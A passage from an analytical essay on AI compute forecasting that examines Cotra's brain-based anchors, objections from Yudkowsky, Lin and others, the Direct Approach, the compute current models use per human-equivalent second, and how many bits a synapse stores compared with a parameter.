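*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further and suggests that the brain's apparently wasteful size is what lets people generalise so well from little data. If so, small networks memorise a great deal and make odd mistakes, while very large ones with the right training would memorise less and understand more. The essay proposes testing this by training networks with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. The hypothesis is speculative, and the essay also mentions evidence against a general human advantage. Networks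 often do about as well as people when both learn the same narrow task from the same small amount of data.

The gap matters for Cotra's forecast because she defines a transformative model as one that speeds up the world economy's growth tenfold, and she expected that to involve jobs and research problems absent from its training data. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Cannell noted that OpenAI had trained it with roughly the computation of a human lifetime. He described it as broader in knowledge and skills than any one person but worse than human experts at carrying out work. Models can now carry out much longer tasks, which supports the case for small models to the extent that the models doing this work are small.

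Even if learning efficiently takes a large network, the finished model might not have to be large. In 2024 Byrnes suggested that most of a large network's capacity during training goes to keeping track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. After training, developers could discard these and compress the rest into a much smaller model. A model that keeps learning on the job would still need some of the extra capacity, but Byrnes guesses that it would use that capacity less than 1 percent of the time.

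## The case that the brain does not determine model size

Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is hardly evidence about how much computing power a machine needs. He gave his reasons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and of Cotra's employer. Estimates of the brain's computation range from Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s to Dettmers's 1e21, but Byrnes and Dettmers both treat their figures as evidence about what a machine needs.

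### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because neurons and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation just as differently. He thinks the comparison of computation seems more reasonable only because people know how brains and chips use energy but don't know how brains or future AI systems use computation. That ignorance, he argues, is no reason to expect the two amounts of computation to match.

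He thinks the computing power an AI needs falls as its designers learn more, and that the brain shows only how much evolution needed with its own methods. He therefore rejects Cotra's figures of 1e16 operations a second and 3e14 parameters, even as the middle of a wide distribution. The first human-level AI might also have an important component that isn't a neural network, in which case a parameter count wouldn't fully describe its size.

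The analogy with watts is weaker than it looks, because the energy a program uses depends on the chip, while the number of operations stays about the same across chips. If a network solves a problem in roughly the way a brain does, its operation count could be similar even if its power consumption differs. How well this works depends on the task. The brain is no guide for arithmetic. For recognising images, the relationship is loose but much better than none, since Shor's gap between a bee and a network shrank to a factor of about 20 once Shah allowed for the bee's other abilities.

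Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind could match a person's with fewer operations than the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps, while a chip can do a billion in the same time. A fast sequential machine can simulate a parallel one by doing the operations one after another, but the reverse is often impossible, so the brain may need a huge number of operations for something a chip could do in a few. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. Because general intelligence evolved much more recently than neurons, he expects the brain's software to be far from optimal too.

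These are good reasons to think a small model is possible in principle. They are weaker evidence that the first transformative model will be small, since today's neural networks are also highly parallel and make limited use of a chip's ability to run steps quickly in sequence. The inference from wasteful neurons to wasteful software is a guess about how evolution works.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent asks whether the estimate is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes a brain-sized network would work. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to that size would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, not far beyond GPT-3. The opponent replies that if the network might not work, the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's, so Yudkowsky can't also call her estimate predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this. His revised position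 is that we can learn very little from the brain about when AI will arrive, and that he separately expects it sooner than Cotra does. This position is more consistent, but it includes no alternative estimate of model size.

Cotra had anticipated part of this criticism. Her draft estimates the cost of one route to transformative AI, and she argued that by the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. If a new kind of AI turned out to be cheaper, her estimate would be too high but still useful as an upper bound. That holds only if the route she estimated would lead to transformative AI. She also used the brain's computation as a starting point to adjust, and had already multiplied it by ten.

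### Whether any size would be enough

Cotra's calculation assumes that the network designs of 2020 include a transformative model at some size, and then estimates that size. In an April 2022 review of Cotra's draft, Jennifer Lin questioned this assumption, which she thought was the main thing in doubt. The brain may depend on some feature of its design that those networks lack and that researchers don't know how to search for.

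Lin's example is a feedforward network learning to add. If all the sums in its training data have totals below 100, it never learns that 99 + 1 = 100. A large network could represent the rule for addition, but training doesn't find it, so no number of parameters is enough for that task with that training.

One reader objected that feedforward networks are much more limited than the designs used for language. Lin agreed, and said she had not shown that those designs would fail. She wanted to rebut one argument for optimism, which starts from a theorem that a large enough feedforward network can approximate practically any function. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

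The disagreement is over the probability that all of Cotra's anchors are too low, which she put at about 10 percent. In a discussion of the review, Kokotajlo suggested that Lin's probability of a missing ingredient was about 50 percent, and Lin agreed. Kokotajlo said that even 5 percent was generous. Replacing Cotra's 10 percent with 50 and shrinking the other weights in proportion lowers the weight on the neural network anchors from 65 percent to 36 and moves the median requirement to the very top of the range that the anchors cover. This change matters more than whether the brain performs 1e15 or 1e16 FLOP/s, and Kokotajlo thought it rested mostly on differing intuitions.

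Evidence since then favours Cotra's view. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds that by early 2026 the scaling laws had mostly held and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. Models have also far surpassed GPT-4. Nobody has trained an unmodified GPT with 3e14 parameters, so Yudkowsky's exact prediction remains untested, but the networks companies have built have not levelled off where he expected.

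Alexander identifies one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation before answering. This partly fits Lin's diagnosis. She pointed out that a feedforward network can't use memory as it works. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use its own text as a kind of memory, which lets it solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass. Its abilities therefore depend on more than its size.

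### A cheaper model that makes the forecast later

The third argument is about how Cotra's forecast uses the brain. The Chinchilla law lets developers get better models for the same computation, which should bring transformative AI closer, yet it makes her forecast later. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* explained that her forecast fixes the parameter count from the brain, so it predicts transformative AI only once developers can train a "sufficiently expensive model", however good models trained with less computation become.

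The effect is easiest to see in a language model for which each token counts as one data point. The first two rows of the table compare Cotra's data formula with the 2022 law for a model with 3e14 parameters. A developer who only wants to match the original plan's performance can instead train a smaller model. The last row shows that model, calculated from the fitted formula for loss with an exponent of 0.35 for both parameters and data.

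| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's data formula | 3e14 | 6.5e14 | 1.2e30 |
| 2022 law, same size | 3e14 | 6e15 | 1.1e31 |
| 2022 law, same performance | 8e13 | 1.6e15 | 7.7e29 |

The same discovery multiplies the computation by nine if the model's size is fixed, but cuts it by a third if its performance is fixed. The model that uses nine times the computation would also perform better than the one originally planned, but Cotra's forecast does not account for this improvement.

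The problem extends beyond Chinchilla. Suppose somebody invents a design that needs a tenth as much arithmetic per parameter. If the model must still use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, it will have ten times as many parameters and need 6.3 times as much data and training compute. It would make more sense for a developer to keep the same number of parameters and use less arithmetic.

Cotra's defence is that her model already allows for improvements like Chinchilla, because it accounts for better methods separately by halving the computation needed for training every two to three years. At that rate, the saving of a third in the table equals about a year and a half of progress. In nostalgebraist's thread, Hilton also doubted that Chinchilla amounted to several years of progress beyond what people should have expected. He calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time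 would need ten times more training computation than Cotra had estimated, which would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone relying on the neural network anchors. After rechecking the draft, nostalgebraist also thought Chinchilla mattered less than it first seemed, because Cotra had given substantial probability to data growing at least as fast as parameters.

The error in the date is therefore modest, but the objection to fixing the model's size still holds. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* explained that the forecast should move later if the brain's size and experience are optimally balanced, because a brain-sized network would then need the extra data, but earlier if the goal is a particular level of performance. Developers want performance, and nobody has shown that the brain is optimally balanced.

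Cotra did lower her estimate of model size in that update, but for a different reason. She had come to think that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough to transform the world, since the resulting systems could soon automate other sciences. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so she expected the model to be appreciably smaller. Her beliefs about the brain had not changed. This fits her claim to use the brain as a starting point, and it also shows how much her estimate depends on the adjustments.

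### Estimating training computation without the brain

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to avoid relying on the brain. They assumed that if a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. They then used scaling laws to estimate how much training it would take to fool the judge. This gives an upper bound, because a model can be excellent without being humanlike. For example, a Go program may play better than any person and still be easy to recognise as a program.

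The method, known as the Direct Approach, relies on the formula for loss, which includes a fixed minimum for the part of human text that no model could predict. The gap between a model's loss and that minimum measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote it. An ideal judge starts at even odds and adds up the evidence until reaching, say, 90 percent confidence. If the gap is 0.01 in natural log units, this takes roughly 200 tokens. A human judge misses many clues and might need ten times as many tokens, or 2,000.

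A forecaster using the method chooses how long a text the model must be able to write without being caught, works out how small the gap must be, and uses the scaling law to calculate the training computation required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the result with trends in investment, hardware prices and algorithms to forecast a date. Cotra's forecast has much the same structure and differs mainly in its method of estimating the computation required.

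The main weakness is the choice of text length. A model needs a gap ten times smaller to fool the same judge for ten times as long. With exponents of 0.35, that takes about 720 times as many parameters and 720 times as much data, so training takes about 500,000 times as much computation. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch's staff and got a range from about 3,000 tokens to 140,000, with a 15 percent chance of a value beyond either end. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the computation by more than nine orders of magnitude. The staff also guessed that people are 10 to 290 times slower than an ideal judge, and that range adds more than eight orders of magnitude to the spread.

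The resulting distribution was so wide that Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct for the part below 1e25 FLOP, which developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. They argue that experiments could narrow the distribution. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90 percent sure whether a person wrote it, which would show how far they fall short of an ideal judge. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go, where they already know how much computation it took to match people. Being testable in this way is an advantage over the brain-based method, which makes few predictions that anyone can check before transformative AI arrives.

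Lin's objection applies here too. The scaling law comes from one kind of network trained on one collection of text, and its fixed minimum may partly reflect the network's limits, such as how much text it can process at once. If so, a model could approach the minimum and still be easy to detect.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the same approach, Barnett gave a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and 1e40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. At 20 tokens per parameter, the central range corresponds to models with about 9e13 to 3e16 parameters, which includes Cotra's 3e14. An estimate that leaves out the brain therefore doesn't necessarily give a small model, although this one is probably too high because imitating people over long texts is such a strict standard.

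### The error in the forecast date

In his 2026 review, Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mostly to her underestimating algorithmic progress. He draws on work by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. They had expected algorithmic progress to contribute a factor of 1.3 a year, but in the data it contributed 3.0.

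Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the goal as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. Correcting only the algorithmic figure gives growth of about 8.3 times a year and shortens the time to 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) separately supports the higher rate. It compared two families of language models and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year.

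Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, but nobody could yet do that for a transformative model. Alexander argues that she should have shortened it instead, since progress is slow on an old, easy task and much faster on the hard ones at the frontier.

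He is less critical of the anchors, whose average is close to the anchor he finds most plausible, though he can't tell whether this was good judgement or luck. He also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because models that aren't transformative can already do tasks that take people far longer than seconds. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, so a model's success at long tasks doesn't show that its training needed long horizons.

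Alexander's finding is weak evidence about whether 3e14 parameters was right, because the date depends only slightly on model size. With effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year, even Shah's much smaller model, which needs 14,000 times less computation, brings the date forward by only four years. Current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so an error in size that large could easily go unnoticed.

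Faster algorithmic progress also lowers the model size that the original estimate implies for today. If the computation needed for training falls threefold each year, it falls about 730-fold between 2020 and 2026. In Cotra's formula, training computation rises as the 1.8 power of model size. If the whole reduction came from smaller models, a model with 3e14 parameters in 2020 would correspond to one with about 8e12 in 2026, compared with about 1.3e14 at the rate of progress she expected. Some of the reduction comes from other sources, such as better training data, so the decrease in model size is uncertain. But the anchors could have been right for 2020 and still be far too large for a model built now.

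With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030, which Alexander notes is close to what many people now expect. Agreement between forecasts can't confirm the amount of computation they assume. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that computation-based models now generally give central dates in the 2030s. They also find that the influential models have not been independently validated, and recommend that outside researchers test the models' core assumptions.

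## What a human-equivalent second of work costs an AI model

Cotra's central estimate is that a transformative model would use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. There is no transformative model yet to check this estimate against, but the same quantity is easy to calculate for existing models.

### Cost at human reading speed

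A dense model uses every parameter for every token, performing about two FLOP per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it performs about 3.5e11 FLOP per token. At four tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, it uses 1.4e12 FLOP per subjective second, about 7,000 times less than 1e16.

Many large models built since then are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a subset of their parameters for each token. The arithmetic is the same, except that only the active parameters count. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on parameter selection in these models, uses two FLOP per active parameter per token.

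Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It therefore needs about 2.1e11 FLOP per token, or 8.3e11 per subjective second. This is 40 percent less than GPT-3 needs, although Kimi is far more capable.

The table adds two models described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so the row uses the estimate of 50 to 300 billion active parameters in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

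| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP per subjective second | Times below 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 3.5e11 | 1.4e12 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 5e10 to 3e11 | 1e11 to 6e11 | 4e11 to 2.4e12 | 4,000 to 25,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.04e11 | 2.1e11 | 8.3e11 | 12,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9e10 | 9.8e10 | 3.9e11 | 26,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3e10 | 2.6e10 | 1.0e11 | 96,000 |

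Outside estimates of active parameters can be far from the true number. Before Moonshot published the details of Kimi K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the actual count. Using four tokens a second also matters a little. People read almost four words a second, and a word averages about 1.3 tokens, so five tokens a second would be more accurate.

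The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes it as the main computational bottleneck at extreme lengths. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many FLOP per token as the company's previous model, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. Most of V3.2's arithmetic at that length must therefore go to attention. Including attention can multiply the estimated FLOP several times over, which is still far less than the factor of thousands needed to reach 1e16.

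### Speed is a choice

Researchers can usually choose how fast a model runs, as Cotra notes, but this doesn't affect how much compute it uses per subjective second. Kimi K3 writes about 62 tokens a second, which takes 1.3e13 FLOP/s. It gets through more than 15 subjective seconds in each clock second, so it still uses 8.3e11 FLOP per subjective second. Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as two to three times faster, but the extra speed doesn't make the model equivalent to a larger brain.

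A model can read much faster than it writes, because the whole text is available at the start and so the hardware can process many tokens at once. Suppose Kimi reads a million tokens on hardware that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s, Cotra's starting figure for the brain. Ignoring the computation used for attention, it reads 4,800 tokens a second and finishes in about three and a half minutes. A person would need almost three days without a break. Since the hardware runs at the same rate as the brain, the model uses about a thousandth of the brain's computation for each token it reads.

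### Hidden reasoning and parallel copies

The unit is less clear when a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, and how much they write varies with the question and the settings. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model that always reasons first and lets users set its effort to low, high or max.

Suppose Kimi writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 50-token answer to a question that would take a person ten minutes. The run uses about 1.05e15 FLOP. Counting every token as data processed gives the usual 8.3e11 FLOP per subjective second. Counting only the answer gives 8.4e13, about a hundred times more. Dividing by the person's ten minutes instead gives 1.8e12 FLOP per second.

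Counting only the answer leaves out the thinking people do before they speak. Epoch AI includes it by assuming that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is about eight tokens a second, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Using thinking speed instead of reading speed doubles every figure in the table, but the models are still thousands of times below 1e16.

Tokens are harder to count for agents, which work through a task in many turns with software tools. At each turn, the model receives the whole history of the task again, but the system reuses most of the earlier results from a cache. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on theoretical physics, lists the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used on each problem. On one problem, about particles carried along in a flow, the model used 5.8 million tokens, of which 5.6 million were cached input and only 62,000 were output. Multiplying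 the total by the arithmetic needed for an uncached token would overstate the arithmetic performed roughly thirtyfold.

Systems can also run many copies of a model at once. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8-hour tasks as Codex adoption soars* reports that the heaviest users inside OpenAI generate more than 60 hours of work a day from Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. That is equivalent to more than two and a half agents running around the clock. Copies doing separate jobs are like a team of people rather than one person with a larger brain, so running more of them does not change the computation each copy uses per subjective second.

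Copies that work on the same job are different, because the job needs all of them. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulated human that could walk for 11 seconds, and the work took 167 missions and 420 independent reviews. The computation for the reviews counts toward the total for the walking program, much as the time a person spends reconsidering counts toward the time they take to decide. To include it, one has to divide the computation for the whole task by the time a person would need.

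### One hour of programming

Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate how much computation GPT-5 uses to do one second of human work. The estimate uses a set of mostly software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. On a task that takes a person about an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. At 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token, that is between 1e16 and 6e17 FLOP. Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives between 2.8e12 and 1.7e14 FLOP for each second the person would have worked.

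| Measure for GPT-5 | Tokens per human second | FLOP per human second | Times below 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 4 | 4e11 to 2.4e12 | 4,000 to 25,000 |
| One-hour task | 28 to 280 | 2.8e12 to 1.7e14 | 60 to 3,600 |

Measuring by the task raises the computation needed per human-equivalent second by a factor of 7 to 70. The top of the resulting range is above Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, 1e14 FLOP/s, but well below Cotra's figure. If Byrnes is right, GPT-5 may already use as much computation for an hour of programming as a programmer's brain does.

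A separate estimate gives a similar answer, near the top of the range for GPT-5. Milkweed calculates in *Compute as People* that, for tasks models can already do, an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI gets about 1e25 FLOP a day from the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or 2.4e14 FLOP/s from each. Each human second takes half a second of H100 time, which is 1.2e14 FLOP.

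Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could stand in for on the tasks that OpenAI's models can do. The central estimate is 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same daily computation by a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s gives only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times fewer, but the two numbers differ by a factor of 70.) Anyone who used the brain to predict how much computation current AI work takes would have guessed much too high, at least for the tasks that models can do.

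### How far to trust the human time

The number of tokens in this example is uncertain by a factor of ten, and few tasks have better figures. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* calls the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work "poorly measured". Some tasks also lack reliable human completion times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so METR relies on experts' estimates or the times of people checking the tasks. METR also says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, which is another reason to divide by the person's time rather than the agent's.

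This number greatly affects compute estimates for office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens over 83 turns on each task in AA-Briefcase, a set of assignments such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Writing those tokens takes 2.5e16 FLOP. The average task cost $10.57, and the written tokens account for only $1.80 of that at Moonshot's prices. If the other $8.77 had all gone on newly read input, at $3 per million tokens, Kimi would have read another 2.9 million tokens and used 6.3e17 FLOP in total. Much of the input was cached, so the true figure is between 2.5e16 and 6.3e17 FLOP.

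Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* doesn't report how long its tasks take people. It describes projects lasting several weeks, with up to five tasks in each week, so a working day per task is a reasonable guess. On that assumption, Kimi K3 used between 9e11 and 2.2e13 FLOP per human second. If an experienced analyst could do each task in an hour, both figures would be eight times higher. Kimi met only 51 percent of the grading criteria, and a person working to that standard might take less time.

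A cost per human second therefore means little without a standard of work. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) treats the scores of people and agents as two curves, each showing how the score changes with the money, tokens or time spent. The ratio between their costs can differ at every score and can also vary with the length of the task. Toby Ord, who used a METR chart to study the hourly cost of agents, points out that a software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. An agent's costs may not rise in the same proportion.

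### What it would take to reach 1e16

More inference could in principle close the gap without a larger network. To use 1e16 FLOP for every second of a one-hour task, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to process about 170 million tokens. At 62 tokens a second, that would take nearly 780 copies running for the full hour. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens written, those tokens would cost about $2,600, while Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. Cotra's virtual human was supposed to be about as cheap as the worker it replaces, so at these prices such a system wouldn't qualify as one.

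Even today's expensive attempts at a problem fall far short of this level. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each of five models up to $300 and 72 hours of working time for each of 68 mathematical conjectures. For $300, Kimi K3 could write 20 million tokens, using 4.2e18 FLOP. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would use that much in seven subjective minutes.

The results also show that spending more doesn't reliably produce an answer. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, but its other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without success.

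A smaller network can still make up for some of its size by reasoning for longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about a quarter as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-AI found that it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it thinks for longer. It does worse, however, on the most complex agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, where longer reasoning helps less if the model never stored the fact.

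### What this means for the parameter count

Cotra converted 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to 3e14 parameters by assuming about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. At reading speed, the models in the table perform 8 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. By the task measure, GPT-5 performs between 56 and 560 per active parameter. At GPT-5's ratios, a model that used 1e16 FLOP per human second would have between 1.8e13 and 1.8e14 parameters, which is below Cotra's median but within her range.

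If Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 1e16 FLOP per human-equivalent second through inference alone, it would perform about 96,000 FLOP per active parameter, nearly a hundred times the top of her range. Its computation per human-equivalent second would have risen 12,000-fold with no change in the network. By her formula, training a model with 104 billion parameters would take about 590 times less computation than her central case, even if running it took the same amount, because it would need less data. If all 2.8 trillion parameters are counted, training would take about 42 times less computation.

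Cotra expected researchers to do more computation with each parameter. Reasoning does this by using the same parameters for many more tokens. Looped transformers do it by running each token through the same layers several times, and Artificial Analysis reports that the company Thinking Machines released a small open model of this kind in November 2026. But Cotra didn't foresee that users would be able to change the ratio of computation to parameters by a factor of a hundred or more after training, by choosing how long the model reasons.

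The reading-speed measure is closer to Cotra's definition, and it is evidence against the anchor because computation per token has barely changed since GPT-3, while the models have improved greatly. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, which raised the score on the company's test of long coding tasks from 56 to 61 percent with the same number of active parameters.

The task measure gives more support to the idea that human-level work takes a lot of computation, since the brain too performs many operations before it produces a word. It is also the better guide to what replacing a worker would cost. But it supports only the part of the anchor about how much computation the model needs to run. If heavy inference eventually brings a transformative system to 1e16 FLOP per human second, Cotra will have been right about the computation but wrong to infer from it that the network would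 have 3e14 parameters.

We can't tell from current systems whether 1e16 is the right level, because both measures include only work that models can already do. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems can't, however much inference they use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70 percent of Codex users in May 2026 had asked for something that would take a person over an hour, so the tasks for which we know the compute are no longer trivial. The remaining tasks could take much more compute per human second, or a better-trained model of the same size might do them with the same compute per human second as today's tasks.

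## Whether one synapse is worth one parameter

Two arguments for a brain-sized model treat a synapse as roughly equivalent to a parameter. Cotra did so when she estimated how often a model should use each parameter, and the reader of her draft who set a minimum of 1e13 parameters started from the number of synapses in the brain. The ratio could be far from one in either direction. If a synapse is equivalent to a thousand parameters, a model with 3e14 parameters is much smaller than a brain. But if one parameter is equivalent to a hundred synapses, a model with 1e12 parameters is already as large as a brain with 1e14 synapses.

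### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of connections, as synapses do. Changes to a weight or a synapse can persist, so both store part of what the system has learned.

A trained network's weight multiplies its input by the same number every time, but a synapse's effect depends on how recently it was active. During a burst of spikes, some synapses weaken and others strengthen. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* explains that a neuron whose inputs mostly weaken could pass on slow signals and damp fast ones, while a neuron whose inputs mostly strengthen could do the reverse. Whether real neurons have such a bias was still unknown. Imitating this might take a few extra numbers per synapse to describe how it weakens and recovers, which would make a synapse worth several parameters, but not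 thousands.

Synapses are also unreliable, because a spike often fails to release any of the chemical that carries the signal. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* reports recordings from connected pairs of neurons in adult rat cortex, in which response size and failure rate both varied greatly. On average, a contact had only about five packets of the chemical ready for release, with a range of one to thirteen.

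Unlike the connections in most artificial networks, synapses come and go. Small ones can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. The brain can therefore store information in where new synapses grow, as well as in how strong they are. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts both the possible locations and the possible strengths. If a new synapse could grow in any of 1,000 places, its location could carry up to ten bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A standard network layer has a weight for every possible connection. If a neuron connects to one in ten of the cells it could reach, a layer that could learn the same wiring needs ten parameters per synapse.

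A parameter is worth more than a synapse because a network can reuse it in many places. A convolutional network can detect edges in an image of 32 by 32 points by applying the same filter of nine weights at every point. If each point had its own weights, the network would need 9,216. Synapses in different places can't share one strength, so a brain has to develop the same detector many times. Language models reuse parameters similarly, applying them to every token in a text. The advantage is greatest for tasks such as early vision, where the same operation is useful everywhere, and could be much smaller for the rest of what a brain does.

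These differences don't obviously cancel out. Wiring and short-term changes could each multiply the number of parameters a synapse is worth by a few or by ten, while reuse could divide it by a thousand in some parts of the brain but barely reduce it in others.

### How many sizes a synapse can have

Storage is easier to quantify. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse, using electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The main block of tissue was about six thousandths of a millimetre across and contained 449 synapses.

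Occasionally one neuron forms two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses have received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell, so they should have the same strength, and any difference between them measures imprecision. The team compared the volumes of the spine heads, the small knobs on a dendrite where these synapses sit, because a larger head generally means a stronger synapse. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the typical standard deviation within a pair was only 8.3 percent of the mean. Across all the spines, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

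They then calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range:

ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor of 1.015 sets how far apart two sizes must be to count as different. Twenty-six equally likely sizes carry 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

The criterion is fairly loose. Neighbouring sizes overlap so much that an ideal observer would tell them apart only 69 percent of the time, so one measurement of a synapse gives less than 4.7 bits. If the sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the errors follow a bell curve, it gives about 3.6 bits. A neuron also can't measure a spine head directly. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse would have to average across 145 to 1,306 spikes to set its size this precisely, depending on how often a spike triggers a release. They noted that a neuron can't recover the stored strength from a single spike.

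Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, studied the same rat tissue again, using a method that doesn't assume a particular overlap. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair, and found 24 sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would store 4.59 bits, but some were more common than others, which lowered the figure to 4.1. This agrees with the earlier result, which is reassuring about the method, but the data are largely the same. The estimate of precision also came from only ten pairs, and the number of sizes has a margin of error of more than five either way.

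Evidence from the cortex suggests that experience sets synapses much less finely. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 cells of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. Their best model of synapse size combined a switch between small and large with graded variation around each. In the 160 cases where one cell formed exactly two synapses on another, the two tended to be both small or both large, but the graded parts of their sizes were unrelated.

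If shared activity determines only whether a synapse is small or large, the synapse stores at most one bit of what the animal has learned. With 77 percent of the synapses small and 23 percent large, it stores at most about 0.8 bits. The remaining variation in size within each group may come mostly from random fluctuation. This doesn't directly contradict the rat results, because the mouse pairs were often far apart and on different branches, while the rat pairs were close neighbours. Neighbours may match so well partly because they share local conditions as well as spikes. Dorkenwald and colleagues no longer saw two distinct groups when they included a broader range of cortical synapses.

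In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) combined published measurements from several mammals, including humans. A spine's volume or surface area typically carried 2.3 to 3.5 bits, or 5 to 11 distinguishable states. These figures measure entropy, which reflects how varied the sizes are. Purely random variation also has high entropy, so the result limits how much a synapse could store but doesn't show that it stores that much.

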